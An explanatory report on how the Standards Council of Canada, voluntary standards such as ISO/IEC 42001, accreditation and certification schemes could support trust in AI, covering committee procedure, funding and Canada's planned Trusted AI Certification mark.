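# How the Standards Council of Canada, voluntary standards and certification can support trust in AI

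## Standards, certification and accreditation, and who does what in Canada

A standard is a document that sets requirements or guidance for a product, a service or a way of working. A committee of people with a stake in the subject settles the text by consensus, and a recognised body approves it. Standards cover, for example, the shape of an electrical plug, how a laboratory measures lead in drinking water, and how a company controls the quality of its work. They are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them compulsory. The Standards Council of Canada (SCC), a federal corporation created in 1970, coordinates this work in Canada and has been extending it to artificial intelligence for several years.

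The hope behind that extension is that people who buy or use AI systems might rely on experts and independent auditors, since few can examine a system themselves. The experts would have to agree on what careful development looks like, and the auditors would have to check who practises it. Whether this works depends on many details, starting with the vocabulary, because several terms sound alike but mean different things.

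### Checking, and checking the checkers

For a standard to have an effect, someone has to check whether a product or firm meets it. This check is called conformity assessment, and it can be a test, an inspection, an audit or a certification. Its cost and reliability depend largely on who does it. A software company can assess its own product and publish a declaration that it conforms. This is cheap and often good enough for low-risk goods, but the company has an obvious interest in a favourable result. A buyer can send its own staff to inspect the product, but a dental clinic doesn't have the staff that a large bank may have, and a supplier with two hundred customers does not want two hundred inspections. The company can also pay an independent organisation (a "third party") to do one assessment that all its customers can use.

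Certification is one form of this independent assessment. A certification body examines a product, person or company against stated requirements, decides whether they are met and, if so, vouches for this in writing. It normally checks at intervals whether the holder still meets them. Certification goes further than a laboratory's test report, which gives only the measurements of the sample tested.

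Accreditation is formal recognition that a certification body, a laboratory or an inspection body is competent and impartial. *A future-ready Canada through standardization*, the Standards Council of Canada's corporate plan for 2025–26 to 2029–30, describes this role by saying that SCC "checks the checkers". People, including those in company marketing departments, often confuse accreditation with certification. A software firm gets a certificate from a certification body, which may itself be accredited.

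Regulators, unlike standards bodies, make rules under a statute and can punish those who break them, but those rules often use the text of standards. The Canadian Electrical Code, for example, is a standard that binds electricians only because provinces and territories adopt it into law. They do so at different times and in different ways, so the same edition can be legally binding in one province but only advisory in another. According to the Standards Council of Canada's 2024–2025 annual report, *Growth and prosperity through standardization*, builders have trouble keeping track of which edition applies where.

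Some voluntary documents on AI are not standards. The federal government has a Voluntary Code of Conduct with six principles: accountability, safety, fairness and equity, transparency, human oversight and monitoring, and validity and robustness. A government department wrote the code, and companies that sign it do not receive a certificate. The principles are also very broad, so a firm that wants to know what "human oversight" requires of its staff will need something more specific. SCC has been preparing a "Standardization Toolbox" of plain-language guides to help small companies apply the principles.

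Some standards apply to products, which an assessor can test directly. Others, called management system standards, apply to how an organisation runs itself, including who is responsible for what, how it identifies risks and what it does when something goes wrong. The best known is ISO 9001, on quality. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard at the centre of SCC's AI work, applies the same approach to organisations that develop, provide or use AI. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 covers the organisation, so a buyer cannot rely on it to show that a particular model gives accurate answers.

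### One certificate, followed up the chain

Suppose a company in Winnipeg sells software that ranks job applicants, and a bank is considering buying it. The bank worries about unfair rankings and about what happens to applicants' data. It cannot see how the company built the model, and a sales demonstration would not resolve these concerns, so it asks whether the company is certified to ISO/IEC 42001.

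The company hires a certification body. Auditors go through the company's policies and records, talk to its staff, and compare what they find with the standard's requirements. If they are satisfied, the certification body issues the certificate and the company sends a copy to the bank.

The bank has reason to believe an auditor it has never heard of because SCC has assessed that certification body and accredited it for this particular standard. Accreditation bodies in other countries evaluate SCC in turn, using ISO/IEC 17011, the international standard for accreditation bodies. The chain of checks ends there, with accreditation bodies evaluating one another.

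Each link covers less than a reader of the certificate might think. SCC judges whether the certification body knows how to audit, but does not evaluate the hiring software. The certification body judges the company's processes, but does not control how the bank will use the rankings. The certificate therefore does not cover the bank feeding the software bad data or letting it reject people without human review.

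The bank should also check that the certificate is accredited. Accreditation is voluntary in most fields. A consultancy can issue an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without it, and that certificate may look much the same as an accredited one.

A company seeking certification pays the certification body, and the certification body pays SCC. SCC earned $11.4 million from accreditation in 2024–2025, a little over 70 per cent of its revenue apart from federal appropriations (all amounts here are in Canadian dollars). At each step the party being examined is also the customer, which is why the rules for certifiers and accreditors put so much emphasis on impartiality. The arrangement is workable, since medical laboratories and certifiers of electrical goods operate under it too.

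### What SCC is, and what it is not

Parliament created SCC through the Standards Council of Canada Act. It is a Crown corporation, which the federal government owns but does not run day to day. Its Governing Council has up to 13 members and reports to Parliament through the Minister of Industry. The government appoints ten members, and the other three sit on the Council because they chair or vice-chair SCC's two statutory advisory committees, one for the provinces and territories and one for the organisations that write standards. In 2024–2025 the head of standards planning at UL Standards & Engagement, an organisation that SCC oversees, held the seat for standards-writing organisations. This is normal in a system built on the participation of interested parties, though it may surprise outsiders.

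SCC's mandate is to promote "efficient and effective voluntary standardization" where the law does not already provide for it. It cannot order a company to follow a standard, and it does not write standards itself. Standards development organisations write them. The corporate plan counts 16 of these organisations, some Canadian and some American. CSA Group, whose mark appears on Canadian appliances, is probably the most familiar. Others include the Bureau de normalisation du Québec, the Canadian General Standards Board, the Digital Governance Standards Institute, Accessibility Standards Canada and UL Standards & Engagement. The standards arm of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, IEEE SA, joined in May 2024 and brought experience with AI and autonomous systems.

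SCC accredits these organisations to develop standards, and it approves the results as National Standards of Canada. (This is a second use of the word "accredit". Accreditation as a standards writer and accreditation as a certifier are separate things, with separate requirements.)

SCC also represents Canada in international standards bodies. The two most important are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national bodies and whose joint publications carry the "ISO/IEC" prefix. Canada takes part in 305 ISO technical committees and 112 IEC technical committees, and more than 2,800 people represent it on them. Canadians hold 244 leadership posts: 198 as convenors, 28 as chairs and 18 as secretaries or committee managers. The relevant committee for AI is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. According to SCC, Canada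 led that committee's work on ISO/IEC 42001 and now leads two follow-up projects, one explaining each requirement and the other giving practical advice on meeting it.

The remaining function is accrediting certifiers, laboratories and inspection bodies. The Standards Council of Canada describes itself as the largest accreditation body in Canada, but it is not the only one. It had 635 accreditation customers across 12 programmes in 2024–2025, including 36 new applicants. Nearly all of these customers must work in fields other than AI, since accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 opened only in the last weeks of that fiscal year.

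SCC does all this with 151 employees. It ended 2024–2025 with a surplus of $5.8 million against a planned $1.0 million, largely because consulting costs were lower than expected and some programme spending was delayed to later years. But its corporate plan forecasts deficits and shrinking reserves, which SCC attributes to rising demand, new compliance duties and a decade of inflation that has eroded its permanent funding. The 2024 federal budget gave it $7.2 million in one-time funding, with the second and final instalment due in 2025–26.

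SCC is a fairly small organisation, but it is involved in most stages of the process. It coordinates the Canadians who help write an international AI standard, advises ministers on how to use standards, and earns fees from the certifiers who audit against them. Britain splits these roles between BSI, the national standards body, and UKAS, the accreditor, while SCC keeps them in separate branches under one chief executive. There is no evidence that this has distorted SCC's AI work, and it helps to have people who understand the standard close to people who assess auditors. Still, SCC has an interest in ISO/IEC 42001 doing well, and it makes sense to read its statements about the standard's benefits with that in mind.

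### Why a government would use voluntary standards for safety

The usual argument for using standards alongside or instead of laws to make AI safer begins with technical detail. A statute can require "reasonable" risk controls, but legislators and their staff rarely have the expertise to work out what those are for a chatbot or a hiring tool. A standards committee can bring in people who build and test such systems, and regulators in several places can then use the same text. The weakness is that the firms with the most engineers to spare often have the most at stake. SCC says in its plan that consensus needs a broad and diverse group of contributors, an aim that costs money to achieve.

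Another common argument for standards is speed. The federal government's bill for a general AI law, introduced in June 2022, died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, while ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of standards, since the bill died because the parliamentary session ended, and the international committee had also been at work for years. Standards are quick only compared with legislation, and the Standards Council of Canada acknowledges in its plan that fast technological change has prompted calls for the standards system to become more agile.

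The trade argument is older and rests on more experience. A company that must meet different requirements in each country pays to meet each set, and this is hardest on small companies. Stephen Head, SCC's policy director, says small firms already work with "impossibly thin margins" before they face separate certifications in every market. A shared international standard can cut these costs. Standards can also hinder trade. SCC says it sees growing signs of protectionism, with countries tempted to write standards that favour their own technology. It cites the European Union's pursuit of "technological sovereignty" in AI as an example.

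The most persuasive reason to certify AI is probably that a credible certificate would let buyers tell careful suppliers from careless ones. When buyers cannot do this, careful suppliers have trouble charging for their extra effort and may stop making it.

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry department, published *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, better known as "AI for All", in June 2026. "AI for All" argues that Canadians must trust AI before they will use it. It cites a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries on trust in AI systems, and it sets a target of raising business adoption from 12 per cent to 60 per cent by 2034.

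Although distrust is real, it may not be what keeps most businesses from using AI. The same strategy cites Statistics Canada's finding that 78 per cent of firms not using AI do not see how it would benefit the goods or services they provide. Certification does not help a company that has no use for AI, but it might help a hospital or bank a lot if it already wants an AI system and has to choose between several suppliers. The case for certification looks much stronger as a way to help such buyers choose than as a way to get the whole economy using AI.

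Some evidence on the benefits of management system certification comes from a study that SCC researchers published in the *Journal of Standardization* in 2024, covering 81 countries from 1993 to 2019. They found that a doubling of a country's ISO 9001 certificates was associated with a rise of 1.3 to 2.2 per cent in patent applications. This small effect is useful evidence against the complaint that standards stifle innovation, but it is little evidence about safety, because patents do not measure whether certified firms make better or safer products. The association is also between national totals, so something else, such as growing export industries, could be increasing both. ISO/IEC 42001 is similar in form to ISO 9001, but a finding about patents does not show whether certification reduces the harms of AI.

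### SCC's AI programme and its money

SCC's work on AI grew out of its work on data. In 2019 it set up a collaborative on data governance so that government, industry, universities and civil society could identify which standards Canada lacked. The group published a roadmap of the gaps in 2021.

The 2021 federal budget provided money specifically for AI by funding the second phase of the national AI strategy of the time. Standards was one of three pillars in ISED's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* and received by far the least money. Of the $443.8 million, SCC received $8.6 million (just under 2 per cent) over five years, from 2021–22 to 2025–26, or about $1.7 million a year. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which funds AI researchers, received $208 million over ten years. The 2024 Fall Economic Statement added $174 million to the strategy, but ISED lists none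 of it under standards.

The $8.6 million supported a conformity assessment programme for AI and a standardization collaborative. The first had more tangible results. SCC piloted the certification of AI management systems and published its lessons in September 2024. It then opened accreditation for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001, in February or March 2025 (its annual report has both dates). In May 2025, SCC and Statistics Canada launched an online hub that helps small firms navigate AI and data governance standards, according to the AI Governance Tracker.

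SCC also reports that it met its 2024–2025 target of 14 new "standardization strategies" for AI and data governance, towards an eventual 65. A strategy counts once the parties have defined the scope and agreed on a work plan, so the figure measures how many projects have started, not how many produced a standard that anyone uses.

ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025) left out the standards pillar on the grounds that SCC is a Crown corporation. The evaluation covered November 2020 to March 2025 and drew on surveys, interviews, case studies and programme data. It discussed the research institutes, the industry clusters and delays in buying computers, but not whether the standards money was well spent. To judge that, a reader has to rely mostly on SCC's own reporting, which compares SCC's results with targets in SCC's own plan.

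The five years of funding ended on 31 March 2026. On 4 June the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) launched "AI for All", in which the government promises to renew funding for SCC's AI programme. The stated aims are to shape global AI standards and build a Canadian industry in AI testing and certification. As a separate initiative, the government also promises a Canadian certificate for trustworthy AI products. The strategy gives no dollar figure for the SCC renewal, but it lists $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the federal body that researches AI risks and evaluates models.

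Department of Finance Canada's *Budget 2026* (2026), dated 5 November, is the next place to look for an amount. NetNewsLedger's *Budget 2026 puts sovereign AI computing at the centre of Canada’s technology* (2026) mentions funding for digital regulation and AI governance, along with support for 500 megawatts of domestic computing capacity. It remains unconfirmed whether that funding includes SCC's renewal and how large the renewal is.

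## How a standard for AI is written and approved

The organisations that SCC accredits will write Canadian AI standards by the same procedure they use for ladders and hockey helmets, however much money SCC's AI programme receives. SCC revised the rules for that procedure in March 2025 and published them in *Exigences et lignes directrices du CCN* (Conseil canadien des normes, 2025). The procedure matters for trust because auditors can only check what a standard requires, and a committee decides those requirements well before any audit.

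### From proposal to publication

Suppose a hospital association wants a standard for software that sorts emergency patients by urgency. It takes the idea to one of the accredited organisations, which must first confirm that an important group, such as an industry, a government or consumers, needs the standard. The organisation then looks for existing standards. If an international or regional one exists or is nearly finished, the Canadian standard has to build on it. The Standards Council of Canada allows exceptions where the international or regional standard would be ineffective or inappropriate, for instance because it gives people too little protection.

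Next, the organisation posts a public notice with the scope of the project and the reason for it. Other standards writers watch these notices for overlap with their own work. The Standards Council of Canada (2021) administers the notices and manages duplication. If the project is still at the proposal stage after six months, the organisation has to post the notice again.

A technical committee drafts the standard. Its members usually fall into four interest categories: producers, users, regulators and "general interest" (people with relevant expertise who do not make, sell, directly use or regulate the product). No category may dominate the voting. The Canadian General Standards Board (CGSB) works with the same four groups, according to its *How standards are developed*, and the Bureau de normalisation du Québec (2025) bases its procedure on SCC's rules. For the patient-sorting software,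 the producers would be software companies and the users mainly hospitals.

Once the committee agrees on a draft, the public has at least 60 days to comment, or 45 days if there is an urgent health, safety or environmental problem. The committee must consider every comment, wherever it comes from, before it votes, but it doesn't have to accept any of them.

To pass, a standard needs the support of more than half of all voting members and at least two-thirds of the votes cast, excluding abstentions. A no vote without a reason counts as not cast. On a committee of 20, a result of 11 in favour and 6 against would fail because 11 is only 65 per cent of the 17 votes cast. If one of the six gave no reason, the standard would pass with 11 of 16 votes, or 69 per cent.

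Consensus does not require unanimity. The previous English edition of the Standards Council of Canada's *Requirements & Guidance* (2019) defines it as general agreement with an "absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues by a concerned interest", reached by a process that considers everyone's views and reconciles conflicting arguments. The current French edition keeps that definition. Neither edition gives anyone a veto, so a lone patient advocate on the committee should get a reasoned answer to an objection but cannot stop the standard.

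After the vote, the organisation does a second review to confirm that the committee followed the procedure. Organisations with "self-declaration" status can declare their own compliance and publish the text as a National Standard of Canada, normally in both English and French, so SCC does not necessarily examine each text itself.

The committee must later review the standard. Under the 2019 rules, the ordinary cycle gave it five years from publication to finish the review and publish or withdraw the standard. The 2025 rules require only a notice within five years and allow up to three more years to complete the update, for a total of eight years, which is very long for a standard about AI. An organisation can instead choose "continuous maintenance", where the committee makes technical changes as needed. SCC recommends this for standards related to health and safety.

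SCC's rules set minimum periods, such as the 60 days for comment, but leave the overall timetable to each organisation. International standards commonly take about three years from proposal to publication, and ISO/IEC 42001 took roughly that long.

### The international route, and how ISO/IEC 42001 took it

ISO and IEC created their joint committee on AI, JTC 1/SC 42, in 2017. Each participating country has one vote, and working groups of experts nominated mainly by those countries do much of the drafting. By January 2023, SC 42 had published 16 documents and was working on 25 more, according to *Discerning signal from noise* (2023), which the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute prepared for SCC. Most of the 16 appeared to be technical reports, which give background and do not set requirements.

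Canada works out its position on each ISO or IEC draft in a mirror committee. The Standards Council of Canada's *SCC Directives Part 1* (2023) sets the rules for these committees, which need at least eight members. Members comment on the draft, and the chair combines their comments into a national position. If the committee holds a formal vote, more than half of the members must take part and two-thirds of the votes cast must be in favour. Colleagues from the same organisation share a single vote. Members who don't respond count as having no objection, and a committee that cannot agree should consider abstaining.

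ISO/IEC 42001 began as a proposal from Canada's mirror committee to SC 42. SCC was publicising the project by November 2020, and in June 2022 it announced a pilot to test certification against the draft. Auditors could therefore try the requirements while the international committee could still change them. The final text appeared in December 2023. Germany proposed the companion standard for auditors, ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO and IEC published in 2025.

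An accredited Canadian organisation can adopt an international standard as a National Standard of Canada. It can adopt the text unchanged or with technical changes, but it has to list and justify each change, and the Standards Council of Canada wants as few as possible. Ideally, the adoption runs alongside the international drafting so that both versions are published together. A Canadian company can buy and follow the international standard without waiting for Canada to adopt it.

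The technical committee that writes or adopts a Canadian standard has to be balanced, but a mirror committee only "should be representative" of the relevant interest groups. In standards, "should" marks a recommendation, and some groups may not count as relevant. This is a weakness because the mirror committee gives Canadians their best chance of influencing an international text. By the time a balanced Canadian committee considers adopting that text, any change means departing from what other countries use.

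### International or Canadian, full or fast

SCC's rules favour international standards, which spare exporters the cost of meeting a different standard in each market. The federal government also promises, in ISED's "AI for All", to align standards with partner countries. A Canadian standard makes most sense where Canadian law or circumstances differ, as with federal accessibility law or Indigenous peoples' claims to control data about themselves. But foreign customers may give little weight to a purely Canadian certificate.

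The committee also has to decide what kind of standard to write. *Standards For Artificial Intelligence Products* (Kashdaran, 2026) lists 36 ISO/IEC documents on AI and related data and software, written for different purposes. ISO/IEC 22989 is a terminology standard. Committees need shared definitions before they can agree on much else, but no one can be certified against a set of definitions. ISO/IEC 5338 sets out processes for an AI system's life cycle. Process standards like this one suit many kinds of system, and an auditor can check the records the processes produce. Like ISO/IEC 42001, though, they do not show whether a particular model works well.

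Performance standards, which set a result the system must achieve, would be more useful to most buyers. For example, a standard could cap the share of urgent patients that the hospital software wrongly sends to the waiting room. Under its rules, SCC prefers requirements of this kind wherever possible. But the acceptable error rate depends heavily on where and how people use a system, and no ISO/IEC scope in Kashdaran's list mentions a pass mark. The list does include test methods, such as ISO/IEC TS 4213 on measuring how well a model sorts things into categories. A hospital can use a test method to compare two suppliers' scores, but not to decide which score is good enough. A committee needs a test method before it can set a pass mark, because otherwise each supplier will measure its errors in its own way.

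The "TS" in that title stands for technical specification, a faster and more provisional document than a full standard. ISO and IEC publish one when the technology is still developing or when they can't yet get the agreement that a full standard needs. By their titles, 20 of the 36 documents are full standards, 6 are technical specifications and 10 are technical reports. Experts seem to have agreed least about testing and bias, the subjects on which a bank or hospital would most like answers. Three of the four documents on testing and validation are technical specifications, and neither of the two on bias is a full standard.

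Canada also has fast options. The Standards Council of Canada (2021) describes a fast-track document that an experienced developer directs, and a temporary document that a certification body writes to certify products in regulated areas. Documents produced quickly can reach users while the problem is still current, but usually fewer people have agreed to them.

The worry about speed is serious. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about two years after Canada's proposal for ISO/IEC 42001 and thirteen months before the standard came out. The standard remained usable because its requirements for organisations apply whatever kind of model they use. New technology can make a test method outdated more easily. TS 4213, published in 2022, covers systems that sort things into categories, so it does not suit a chatbot's free-form answers well. A committee can make its text last longer by keeping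 it general, but then the auditor has less to check.

### Two Canadian standards, and whether an auditor could check them

CAN/DGSI 101, formerly CAN/CIOSC 101, is a standard from the Digital Governance Standards Institute. It sets minimum requirements for the ethical design and use of automated decision systems. These are software that makes decisions about people or helps staff make them, such as programs that screen loan applications or benefit claims.

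Accessibility Standards Canada published the other standard, CAN-ASC-6.2, in 2025. It covers AI systems that people with disabilities use or that affect them. Kashdaran summarises its requirements as aimed at "identifying, removing and preventing barriers in AI systems", in line with the Accessible Canada Act. A barrier might be a chatbot that does not work with a screen reader, or a hiring tool that marks down candidates who speak slowly in a video interview.

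An auditor can fairly easily check whether a company has identified barriers if the standard specifies how to look for them. The auditor can ask who searched, what they tested, whether people with disabilities took part, and what they found. Removal of a known barrier is even easier to check, since someone can test the system again. Prevention is harder to check. An auditor can confirm that a company has a prevention plan, but not that no barrier will ever appear, particularly if the supplier updates the model every few weeks. The word "ethical" raises a bigger problem, because two honest auditors could disagree about whether the same loan software was designed ethically, unless the detailed clauses turn that word into specific duties.

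For comparison, here is an invented clause: "Before each release, at least five people who use screen readers shall attempt the ten most common tasks, and the supplier shall fix any failure before release." An auditor could check compliance in an afternoon, but the clause is rather crude. Five testers may be too few for a government benefits portal and too many for a three-person start-up, and a supplier could pass while ignoring users who are deaf.

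If a standard is intended for certification, SCC's rules require its introduction to say so. The committee must base the standard on requirements "stated, to the extent possible, in measurable terms" (Standards Council of Canada, 2019 edition) and explain the reasons for those requirements. The 2025 edition keeps both duties. The final draft of ISO/IEC 17007 (ISO, 2025) gives standards writers, regulators and certification bodies guidance on producing documents suitable for this kind of checking.

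The phrase "to the extent possible" can be read in many ways, and committees have an incentive to use it. Members who disagree about the right error rate can often agree on the word "appropriate", which lets the draft move forward. General wording is sometimes better, because a bank and a small clinic should not have to do identical things. But it leaves the auditor, who is paid by the client, to decide in private what the standard requires.

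### Who sits on the committees

It therefore matters who takes part in reaching agreement. Mirror committee members pay no fees, but the Standards Council of Canada does not pay them for their time. The committees work in English, and SCC can remove members who miss three ballots in a row. The requirements are stricter for experts who want to join an international working group, where much of the drafting happens. They need a written declaration from their employer showing that they have enough time and money. A large software company can easily sign that declaration, but a tenants' association worried about automated rental screening or a start-up with five employees probably can't.

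The limit of one vote per organisation prevents a single company from packing a mirror committee with its staff, but it does not limit the combined influence of ten companies that want the same thing. The balance rule does address that problem on Canadian technical committees. Readers can check a committee's balance because the opening pages of a National Standard must name its members or give the number in each category.

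The usual categories also don't quite fit AI, because they suit products that people buy and use. A patient ranked by the hospital software does not make, buy, use or regulate it. SCC's definition of an interested party covers anyone the standard may affect, so a committee could include a patients' group if someone thinks to invite one.

Companies belong on these committees because a standard cannot protect anyone if no firm can follow it. A large industry presence does not prove that companies weakened ISO/IEC 42001 or any other AI standard. The main concern is unequal influence over drafting, since someone who attends every working group meeting can shape a sentence over months, while a volunteer who first sees it at the comment stage has a few weeks to object.

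One remedy is to pay people to take part. SCC offers some financial assistance to mirror committees and to Canadians who lead international ones. For Canadian standards, the writing organisation has to look for resources when a committee needs consumer or public representatives, but it does not have to use its own operating budget, so this duty helps little if no one else provides the money. SCC also launched an Innovation Initiative in 2018 to fund Canadian innovators who wanted standards work suited to their products, and planned 63 strategies by the end of 2022. The Schwartz Reisman Institute notes that the data governance collaborative saw the initiative as a possible way to bring in more small firms.

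That collaborative was an attempt to hear from more people. It consulted 220 Canadians, some from Indigenous organisations and standards bodies, according to the Standards Council of Canada's *Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Standardization Strategies and Tools* (2025). Its 2021 roadmap recommended areas for new standards or new ways of checking them, and one section covered Indigenous data sovereignty, the right of Indigenous peoples to govern data about them. SCC set up its AI and data governance programme in 2022 partly to act on those recommendations.

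The roadmap's influence on who writes the standards is much less clear. In January 2023, a year and a half after the roadmap, the Schwartz Reisman Institute was still urging SCC's new AI collaborative to include more small businesses and Indigenous participants. It warned that systemic barriers keep minority groups from taking part in such processes more than rarely. The institute also suggested that companies and academics work together and bring their results to committees without having to join them, which would suit researchers who have a useful finding but can't commit to three years of meetings.

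In September 2025 SCC invited proposals for funded projects on new areas of AI standardization, with contracts of about twelve months. The tender page recorded 301 unique downloads of the main document in English and 28 in French. These figures suggest some interest but do not show who won a contract or what they produced. SCC's 2025 online hub helps small firms with existing standards, but a firm that wants to influence a future standard still needs someone with time to sit on a committee.

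## Deciding what to certify and writing the certification scheme

Even with a good standard, a certifier must still decide what to certify. A certificate can cover an organisation, a development process, a particular AI system or a person, and buyers easily confuse these. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), a working group of academics, auditors and people from AI companies warns that many readers mistake management system certificates for product certificates. The institute set up this AI Certification Working Group with the Responsible AI Institute and the World Economic Forum, and the group began its discussions in 2021.

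### Organisation, process, product or person

Suppose a credit union wants to buy a tool that drafts loan advice for its members. The supplier might hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which certifiers issue under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the rulebook for certifying management systems. From the certificate, the credit union learns that auditors saw the supplier's procedures in use. It learns very little about the tool, because ISO/IEC 42001 sets rules for the organisation "instead of assessing a single tool" (Sartoretto, 2025, *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness*).

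A certificate for the supplier's development process comes a bit closer. It would fall under ISO/IEC 17065, which covers products, services and processes. The credit union might learn that the supplier tests every release on a fixed set of loan files and keeps the results, but not how many mistakes the tests found. Safety engineers have long worked this way. The working group cites IEC 61508, a standard for safety-critical electronics and software, and credits it with good results even where engineers could not list every hazard in advance.

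A product certificate, also under ISO/IEC 17065, names the tool and says that it met stated requirements when someone evaluated it. This is closest to what the credit union wants to know. The certificate has to cover the finished tool, because one for the underlying language model would not apply to the tool. *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*, a July 2026 discussion paper from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, points out that two tools built on similar models can carry very different risks depending on their design and use.

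People can be certified too, under ISO/IEC 17024. They usually have to pass an examination and renew the certificate every few years. The credit union would learn from such a certificate that the supplier's head of testing knows the accepted methods, but she would keep the certificate if she took another job.

The working group wants "joint certification", which would combine a product evaluation with a management system audit. It argues that generative AI has too many unknowns for product tests alone, while an audit of the organisation misses the risks of a specific use. This argument seems right to methodical buyers and regulators, but joint certification means paying for two assessments. It may also need fewer new rules than the group suggests, because ISO/IEC 17067, the international guide to product certification schemes, already describes a type of scheme in which the certifier tests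 the product, audits the maker's management system and keeps checking both.

### What a scheme has to settle

A standard contains the requirements, and the certification scheme adds everything else two certifiers would need to reach the same verdict on the same product. Under ISO/IEC 17067, the scheme owner has to write down the scope (which products and uses), the requirements, what evidence counts, how the certifier picks samples, and the rule for deciding from the results whether to certify. The owner also needs rules for the period after certification: surveillance, what the holder may print next to the mark, when the certifier suspends or withdraws the certificate, and how people can complain or appeal.

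A careless choice in any of these parts of the scheme can make the certificate worthless, even though most of them look like paperwork. If the supplier picks the test files, it will pick easy ones. If the scheme has no decision rule, a certifier who wants to keep a client can call almost any result acceptable.

Anyone can own a scheme, including a government, a trade association or a certifier. The Responsible AI Institute's *RAI Institute Launches First-of-Its-Kind AI Certification Pilot with Standards Council of Canada* describes a scheme based on the institute's own framework. Private owners can move quickly, but they also decide what "responsible" means. The working group objects to leaving that decision to them or to standards committees. It cites a count of more than 170 frameworks for ethical AI, from which a supplier can choose the one that suits it, and complains that people already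 use guidance documents for certification, which their publishers never intended.

Its remedy is for governments to set the objectives and for certifiers to check whether they are met. Elected governments have a better claim than certifiers to decide how to trade off fairness against accuracy in lending. The group also asks governments to create demand for certificates, though several of its contributors worked for firms that sell audits or other assurance services.

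### When the certified thing changes

Certifiers can assume that a kettle in a shop has the same design as the one tested in the laboratory, but AI suppliers often cannot promise that their product will match the version tested. They release new versions, and the working group asks whether they can reproduce old ones. User feedback and new data can also change how a system behaves. The loan tool could change without any action by its supplier if another company runs the underlying model and updates it.

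The main sets of rules deal with this quite differently.

| Rules | New model version | New data | New use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 (organisations) | Auditors usually look at it in the next yearly audit | Same | Holder needs an extension if the certificate's scope leaves the use out |
| ISO/IEC 17065 (products) | Holder reports changes that may affect conformity; certifier decides whether to evaluate again | Same | Certificate covers only the uses in its scope |
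| EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | New assessment if the change was unplanned and affects compliance | No new assessment for continued learning within limits set in the original one | New assessment if the intended purpose changes |
| Medical devices with an approved change plan | No new application if the plan covers the change | Same, for retraining described in the plan | New application, as a rule |

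Under the management system rules, a supplier could replace the whole model in March and discuss it with an auditor in November. This is reasonable for a certificate about the organisation, because the auditor's checks include how well it handles changes, but it would be a poor rule for a certificate about a product.

Evaluating every version from scratch can leave certificates out of date. If an evaluation takes six weeks and the supplier releases monthly, the certificate will always describe an old version. Suppliers might also put off security fixes to avoid paying for another evaluation.

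Medical device regulators have the most useful approach to AI systems that change after approval. Health Canada and the US Food and Drug Administration let makers of devices that use machine learning submit a plan saying what they expect to change, how they will test each change and what result they need. Once the regulator accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again. The EU's exemption for planned changes is similar. The approach works less well when a supplier switches to a new general-purpose model, because nobody can say in advance what else will change with it. A vague plan could also allow almost any change, so the certifier has to be willing to reject one.

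### The mark Canada has promised

The federal government will face all of these choices with the certificate it promised in June 2026. In "AI for All", ISED gives only one sentence to the programme, called Canada Trusted AI Certification, which is meant "to help Canadians identify trustworthy AI products in the marketplace". The next item in the list is the renewal of SCC's AI funding, but the strategy does not connect the two or put SCC in charge of the mark.

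The July discussion paper adds that the programme is in development and will help "Canadians and businesses identify responsible AI systems". The change of wording may mean nothing, but it could matter because a consumer choosing a homework app and a hospital buying diagnostic software need different information, and "responsible" fits a company's conduct better than a product's error rate. The Government of Canada (2026) took comments from 23 July to 23 September on five transparency topics, such as labelling AI-generated content and tracking serious incidents, but not on certification. No further details of the programme seem to have come out since.

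If the mark is for products, SCC's accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 will not be enough to run the mark. The programme would need a product scheme with its own requirements, and the government has not said which standards it would use. It has not set risk levels either, so a grammar checker and a tool that sorts emergency patients might get the same mark.

Either a ministry or SCC could have a conflict of interest as the scheme's owner. The strategy includes a $500 million growth fund through which the government may take equity stakes in promising Canadian AI firms, and a plan to make the government an "anchor customer" for Canadian technology. A ministry that owned the scheme could therefore be setting rules for products made by companies that the government partly owns and buys from. SCC is further from ministers, but if it owned the scheme, it would be accrediting certifiers to apply its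 own scheme. An owner outside both would be easier to trust, but it would need funding.

Who pays is also open. The strategy contains no budget for the mark and no word on fees.

The government has not said whether the mark will be voluntary. *AI for All* (2026), by the law firm BCF, describes it as voluntary certification, which is reasonable because no duty to hold it appears anywhere. *Canada's AI for All Strategy*, by the law firm Blakes, finds it unclear whether the government has prepared legislation to support the programme, and CPA Ontario's *Canada's National AI Strategy* notes that there is no mention of a standalone AI law. A compulsory mark would need such a law, but a voluntary one could probably do without it because Canadian trademark law already provides for certification marks.

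Federal departments could prefer or require certified products when they buy AI, and the working group thinks this may be one of the best ways to create demand for certification. Certifiers have to spend money on methods and training before they earn anything, so even an informal notice that a requirement will apply in a year or two might persuade them to start. But departments could commit to a scheme before anyone knows whether it works, and shut out small suppliers that cannot afford it. They would reduce that risk by preferring certified products at first, and requiring them only for high-risk uses once several certifiers are operating. The Ontario Society of Professional Engineers (OSPE), which welcomed the programme, advises engineering firms to engage with federal procurement before officials set the eligibility criteria.

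### Proposals and worries

*AI for All Needs Assurance for All* (Abaniwonda, 2026) makes the most ambitious proposal, a shared public assurance service that smaller buyers could turn to for help. It would link SCC, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the National Research Council and the three national AI institutes. Most systems would get shared evaluation, including deliberate attempts to make them fail. Higher-stakes systems would get a formal assessment against standards. For the most critical systems, such as software that supports clinical decisions, the service would aim for mathematical proof that the system behaves as specified.

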